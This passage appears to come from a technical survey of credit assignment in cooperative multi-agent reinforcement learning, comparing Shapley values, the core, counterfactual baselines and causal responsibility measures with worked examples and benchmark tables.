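Shouting earns a large bonus because it is rare and moves agent 3 far from its usual behaviour. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, agent 1 would do best to shout in about 21% of episodes, which would lower the expected team reward from 0.45 without shouting to 0.37. By contrast, the average agent-specific effect of a shout through agent 3 is −0.4, which has the right sign because the effect measures the outcome. However, Triantafyllou and colleagues used these effects to analyse finished episodes and left their use in multi-agent reinforcement learning for future work.

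Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way. They argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener that learns only from the game's reward will ignore useless ones. In the example, agent 3 would learn to ignore the shouts. But they note that this protection depends on repeated contact. It also does not extend to influence that a teammate cannot ignore, such as when a robot parks in a doorway and everyone else has to change route.

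Language-model teams provide evidence that an agent's influence can grow without the team performing better. Zhang and colleagues tracked the influence of the planner and its partner, the agent that returned blanks, during training with a shared reward. The planner's influence grew strongly while its partner's fell towards zero, and after 150 training steps the team's reward collapsed. Their remedy adds an influence bonus to the credit for the final answer. The printed formula gives a negative score to steps that make the next output more likely, which is presumably an error. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

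| Base model | Single agent | Pair with shared reward | Pair with the full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Removing only the influence bonus lowered the 7B team's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 45.3%, so the bonus appears to help when one agent has stopped contributing.

Another part of the remedy links influence directly to the outcome. The reasoning agent can discard its earlier work and restart. To judge a restart, the method hides the discarded work and measures whether the final answer becomes more or less probable. If the answer was correct, the agent gains a point if hiding the work made that answer more probable and loses a point if hiding it made the answer less probable. For a wrong answer, the method reverses the signs.

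## Dividing an outcome that several agents caused together

Knowing the effect of every action does not determine how to share the credit. In the attack example, where the team scores if agents 1 and 2 both attack, the individual differences after a success were 1, 1 and 0, which add up to twice the reward. Suppose instead that any two attackers are enough, and all three attack without seeing one another. If any one agent had held back, the other two would still have scored, so each agent's difference is 0. An outcome like this is overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed.

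Both reward rules are simple and free of noise, so better estimates would not help. What is missing is a rule for sharing.

### The Shapley value

The best-known sharing rule comes from cooperative game theory and dates from 1953. Let $v(S)$ be the reward if only the agents in the coalition $S$ had acted as they did and the others had been absent. Assemble the team one agent at a time, and credit each agent with the change in $v$ when it joins. These credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all orders:

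$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before agent $i$.

For now, an "absent" agent is one that holds back. In the attack example, agent 1 completes the winning pair in half of the joining orders and agent 2 in the other half, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If any two attackers are enough to win, the second agent to join always makes the difference. Each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

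The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms, which *MACIE* lists without arguing for them. They are not all of the same kind:

| Axiom | Requirement | Fact about causes or choice about fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Null player | An agent that never changes $v$ gets 0 | Close to a fact, since credit for contributing presupposes some effect |
| Symmetry | Agents that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares | Whether they make the same difference is a fact; equal shares are a choice |
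| Efficiency | The shares add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ | A choice, since effects need not add up |
| Additivity | If the reward is the sum of two rewards, so are the shares | A choice about bookkeeping |

The Banzhaf index, another measure from game theory, satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency. It averages an agent's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other agents, with equal weights. In the attack example, it also gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But if any two attackers are enough, it gives each agent 1/2, for a total of 1.5, while the Shapley value gives each agent 1/3. No experiment could show which is correct, because both follow from the same values of $v$.

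### What an absent agent does

In a running environment, an absent agent still has to do something. Changing what it does changes the Shapley values:

| Absent agents | Agents 1 and 2 must both attack | Any two attackers are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 each |
| Attack | 0, 0, 0 | 0 each |
| Attack half of the time | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/6 each |

The shares add up to the reward minus what a team of absent agents would have earned. If absent agents attack half the time, that team would have earned an average of 0.25 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. This leaves 0.75 and 0.5 to divide. For the first rule, COSAC's sequential credits were 0.25, 0.5 and 0, because they follow only the order in which the agents moved. Averaging over both orders of agents 1 and 2 gives each of them 0.375.

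Removing an agent can give another answer, as with the robot that blocks a corridor by standing still. Estimating the effect of removal usually requires a simulator, because a critic trained only on full teams has no data on smaller ones.

*MACIE* has absent agents follow a baseline policy that the user chooses. The baseline can be a random policy, one that does nothing, or an earlier version of the trained policy.

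### The cost of averaging over coalitions

An exact calculation for $n$ agents needs $2^n$ coalition values, which is 1,024 for ten agents and over a million for twenty. In a noisy environment, each value is an average over several runs.

The usual shortcut is to sample random orders. Each order needs at most $n$ new coalition values and gives one marginal contribution for every agent. Within an order these contributions add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so the estimated shares satisfy efficiency however few orders are sampled, but they satisfy symmetry only on average. With 100 orders, agent 1's share in the attack example has a standard error of 0.05, so two equally important agents could easily get 0.45 and 0.55.

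Shapley Counterfactual Credits (2021), an early method for multi-agent learning, relied on sampling. Zhao and Xie (2025) object in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it loses properties such as symmetry.

*MACIE* samples coalitions rather than orders and recommends about $N \log N$ of them, or 23 for ten agents. Its printed algorithm adds up weighted contributions over the sample without correcting for the missing coalitions. With uniform sampling and ten agents, the sum would average about 4.5% of the true value. *MACIE* then rescales the scores, which removes this common factor but not the sampling noise.

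It also gives each pair of agents a synergy score, which is the loss from replacing both agents minus the losses from replacing each one alone. A positive score is supposed to indicate cooperation and a negative one interference or redundancy, but these labels appear to be reversed. For agents 1 and 2 in the attack example, the score is $1-1-1=-1$, although neither agent's attack works without the other's. If any two attackers are enough, the score is $1-0-0=1$, although agent 3 could take the place of either one.

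### What a learner needs

An agent can learn to help its team without knowing its share of the reward, so a fair division is not automatically a better training signal. Suppose the agents choose independently and absent agents follow their current policies. Fix agent $i$'s action and average over everyone else's. Every bracket in the Shapley formula then has the same average, and the weights sum to 1, so

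$$E[\phi_i \mid a_i] = E[R \mid do(a_i)] - E[R]$$

COMA's counterfactual advantage has the same average as the Shapley value, so the Shapley value can improve on it only by reducing noise. It does so in the attack example. When agent 1 attacks, both credits average 0.25, but COMA's is either 0.5 or 0 depending on what agent 2 does, while the Shapley credit is either 0.375 or 0.125.

If absent agents take a default action instead, a division that adds up can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose either of two robots can deliver a box alone for a reward of 1, but they get in each other's way if both try, and the reward falls to 0.8. Robot 2 always tries. Robot 1 should therefore stay out of the way, because joining in costs the team 0.2. With "stand still" as the default, robot 1's Shapley value for joining is

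$$\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(0.8-1)=0.4$$

and its value for standing still is 0. It learns to join because half of its credit comes from an imaginary team in which robot 2 does nothing. The difference reward gives the correct answer, −0.2.

Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, subtracts a weighted mixture of three baselines from the predicted return instead of dividing the reward. The first baseline averages over only the agent's own action, as in COMA, and the second averages over the actions of the whole team. The third averages over the actions of a group of agents that a neural network's attention weights mark as closely linked to the agent. All three average over the agent's own action, so the mixture leaves the expected update unchanged.

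MACA can reward an agent for an overdetermined success. If three agents each attack half of the time and any two attackers are enough, COMA gives each agent 0 when all three attack, while MACA's whole-team baseline gives each 0.5. The drawback is that this baseline also credits agents whose actions made no difference.

Zhao and Xie tested MACA with five runs per map. On six maps from SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark, MACA won 63% to 79% of battles, 17 to 35 percentage points more than the best competitor on each map. COMA never won more than 7%. The next table shows MACA's win rates with some of its baselines switched off.

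| Baselines in use | 5 marines against 6 | 10 Protoss units against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Whole team and linked group | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| Whole team only | 79.2% | 55.8% |
| Linked group only | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Own action only | 0.9% | 0.3% |

With a perfect critic, every row would have the same expected update, so the large gap between the first and last rows is not evidence that MACA attributes the reward to agents more accurately.

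Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, do require the credits to add up, but they replace the Shapley value with the core. This is the set of divisions in which no coalition gets less than it could achieve on its own. The core can be empty. If any two attackers are enough and absent agents hold back, each of the three pairs is entitled to 1, which would take a total of 1.5. Their method, CORA, therefore allows a shortfall $\epsilon$:

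$$\sum_{i\in N}A_i = A_N, \qquad \sum_{i\in C}A_i \ge A_C-\epsilon \quad\text{for every coalition } C$$

$A_C$ is the expected gain over the usual return when coalition $C$ takes its recorded actions and the others follow their policies. CORA minimizes $\epsilon$ plus a small penalty on unequal credits.

For example, suppose agent 1 tries an action that has an advantage of 5 if agent 2 behaves as usual. At the same time, agent 2 tries a new action that would have an advantage of −5 if agent 1 behaved as usual. Agent 2's action spoils agent 1's, so their joint advantage is −5. A shared signal would penalise both agents, whereas CORA gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5. The Shapley value gives the same numbers here.

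In general, though, the core does not preserve the average update as the Shapley value does. If agent 1 attacks half of the time and agent 2 attacks 90% of the time, agent 1's attack should get an average credit of 0.45, but CORA gives it about 0.43. Despite this small bias, CORA reached higher win rates than MAPPO and HAPPO on five StarCraft maps, over eight runs per map. It also did better on four of five simulated robot tasks, with HAPPO slightly ahead on the other. MAPPO and HAPPO both use the same advantage for all agents, so these tests do not show whether the core works better than the Shapley value.

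CORA needs a lot of computation even though it samples coalitions. By default it samples about half of them, or 127 for a team of eight. With 64 sampled sets of teammates' actions per coalition, each of its two critics makes 8,128 predictions for every step of play. In a game with five agents, sampling 10 of the 30 possible coalitions was enough for competitive results.

### Redundant workers in a language-model team

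*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for a team in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers, who carry them out with tools such as web search. One language model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward combines the team's success (0 or 1), its own marginal credit, and a small bonus for valid tool calls.

SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy) calculates a worker's marginal credit as the team's result minus the result when a mask hides that worker's contribution. Despite its name, it does not average over coalitions. Because it removes only one worker at a time, it would give 1, 1 and 0 in the attack example, and 0 to everyone if any two attackers were enough. If two workers independently find the same fact, neither gets any marginal credit for it.

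In SHARP, the planner's marginal credit is a multiple of the average positive credit of its workers. Because the result is 0 or 1, this average is the share of workers whose removal would have turned a success into a failure. A planner that assigns two workers to check each other gets no marginal credit when both find the right answer. It gets the maximum if it uses only one of them and the team depends on that worker. SHARP therefore discourages double-checking, although the shared part of the reward still favours correct answers.

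The table compares SHARP with MATPO, which trains a similar team on a shared reward. Both use Qwen3 8B.

| Test | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text (general assistant tasks) | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts on websites) | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES (retrieval and reasoning) | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

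The MuSiQue test set has only 200 questions, so the lead there is seven or eight questions. Giving marginal credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00. Calculating the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

After training, removing a worker's contribution turned a success into a failure in 12.96% of cases and a failure into a success in 4.40%. In the remaining 83% or so, it did not change the outcome. Some of those workers were probably useless, but a deletion test cannot distinguish a useless worker from one whose work a teammate duplicated.

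Any mistakes in the reward also carry over to the credits. One question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed then, and the team answered accordingly. Without the worker, the team answered "Democratic-Republican". *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents this worker as harmful.

### Skill and luck in one agent's actions

Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment, the single-agent method of Li and colleagues, treats one agent's actions at different times as the players in the Shapley formula, so it divides credit among actions rather than agents. To leave an action out, the method replaces it with a new draw from a baseline policy. It reuses the noise from the recorded run wherever the state and action match that run.

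Their main test separates skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin determines it early on, and later actions have no effect. For a version with just these two decisions and an agent that chooses at random, the Shapley credits are:

| Run | Reward | First action | Last action |
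|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, correct last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, coin wins | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, coin loses | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The last action on the luck branch correctly gets exactly 0. The first action gets credit or blame for the coin flip in each run, and these cancel out only on average. If the coin were flipped after the last action, the method would draw a new coin whenever that action changed, and the useless last action would get 0.19 after a win and −0.19 after a loss.

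In the full test, with 100 steps and 50 runs per method, several existing methods matched or beat the Shapley method when rewards had no added noise. With noise of standard deviation 3, the Shapley method succeeded more often than all of them.

The credits depend on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues examined a 13-step run in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. When the baseline is a random policy, nearly every step gets similar credit, because one mistake would ruin the run. When the baseline is a policy that can navigate but ignores keys and walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit.

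The credits in this method must add up, because they replace the original rewards and the agent learns to maximise their total. The best policy stays the same if that total equals the original return minus a quantity the agent can't influence, which is the case with a fixed baseline policy. During training, however, Li and colleagues use the agent's own current policy as the baseline. The expected total is then 0 for every policy, so the agent has nothing to maximise unless the baseline is frozen during each update. Wolpert and Tumer encountered the same problem with aristocrat utility.

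Giving several agents separate shares of the team reward can be unsafe even if the shares add up over time. In the box-carrying example, a robot learned to idle under a split whose shares added up exactly to the team reward.

### Minimal causes and degrees of responsibility

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, instead start by asking whether an action was part of a minimal cause of a particular outcome. Their basic tool is the but-for test from law. A set of actions is a but-for cause if changing all of them would have changed the outcome and changing only some of them would not have.

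In the attack example, agent 1's and agent 2's attacks are each a cause. If any two attackers are enough and all three attack, no single attack is a cause, but every pair of attacks is. The test therefore finds causes where the individual differences were all 0.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility in terms of causes. If $k$ actions would have to change and the agent contributed $m$ of them, its degree is $m/k$. When there are several causes, they use the one that gives the highest value. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead propose a weighted average over all causes. The table adds a third rule, which requires agent 1 and at least one other agent to attack. In the table, all three agents attack, and any agent treated as absent holds back.

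| Measure | Agents 1 and 2 needed | Any two enough | Agent 1 and one other needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual difference | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 each | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Core | Any split between agents 1 and 2 | Empty | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 each | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Average over causes, equal weights | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 each | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

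The average over causes agrees with the Shapley value in the first two cases but not in the third. The Chockler–Halpern degrees do not add up to 1, which is reasonable for responsibility, since two people who each had the power to prevent an accident can both be fully responsible. But someone dividing a fixed payment or compensation bill needs shares that add up to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise required efficiency when they divided the effect of a treatment between a clinician and an AI system.

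Sequences of actions make causes harder to define. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have poisoned it at a second opportunity if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing both decisions, so the but-for test counts the later decision not to poison as part of the cause of death. But the assassin made that decision only because the water was already poisoned. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the alternative scenario. Otherwise, they treat the change to that action as a contingency, a further change needed to produce the alternative outcome.

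Chockler and Halpern's formula counts contingencies in $k$, so an assassin with a backup plan has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while one without a backup plan has a degree of 1. Being more determined to kill therefore lowers an assassin's responsibility. The newer formula leaves an agent's own contingent actions out of $k$, so both assassins have a degree of 1.

One test of these definitions used a card game with two agents playing against two opponents. In one five-round draw, there were 19 combinations of causes and contingencies, each describing changes that would have won the game. Changing the definition to move actions chosen on different information out of the causes, or to remove causes that were not minimal, could change the two agents' degrees by 0.5 to 1.12 in total, depending on the formula.

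Their method is meant to hold agents accountable, not to train them. It assumes full knowledge of the policies and of the noise in the recorded episode, and it searches all alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising combinations of changes. It then applies Chockler and Halpern's formula to the causes it finds.
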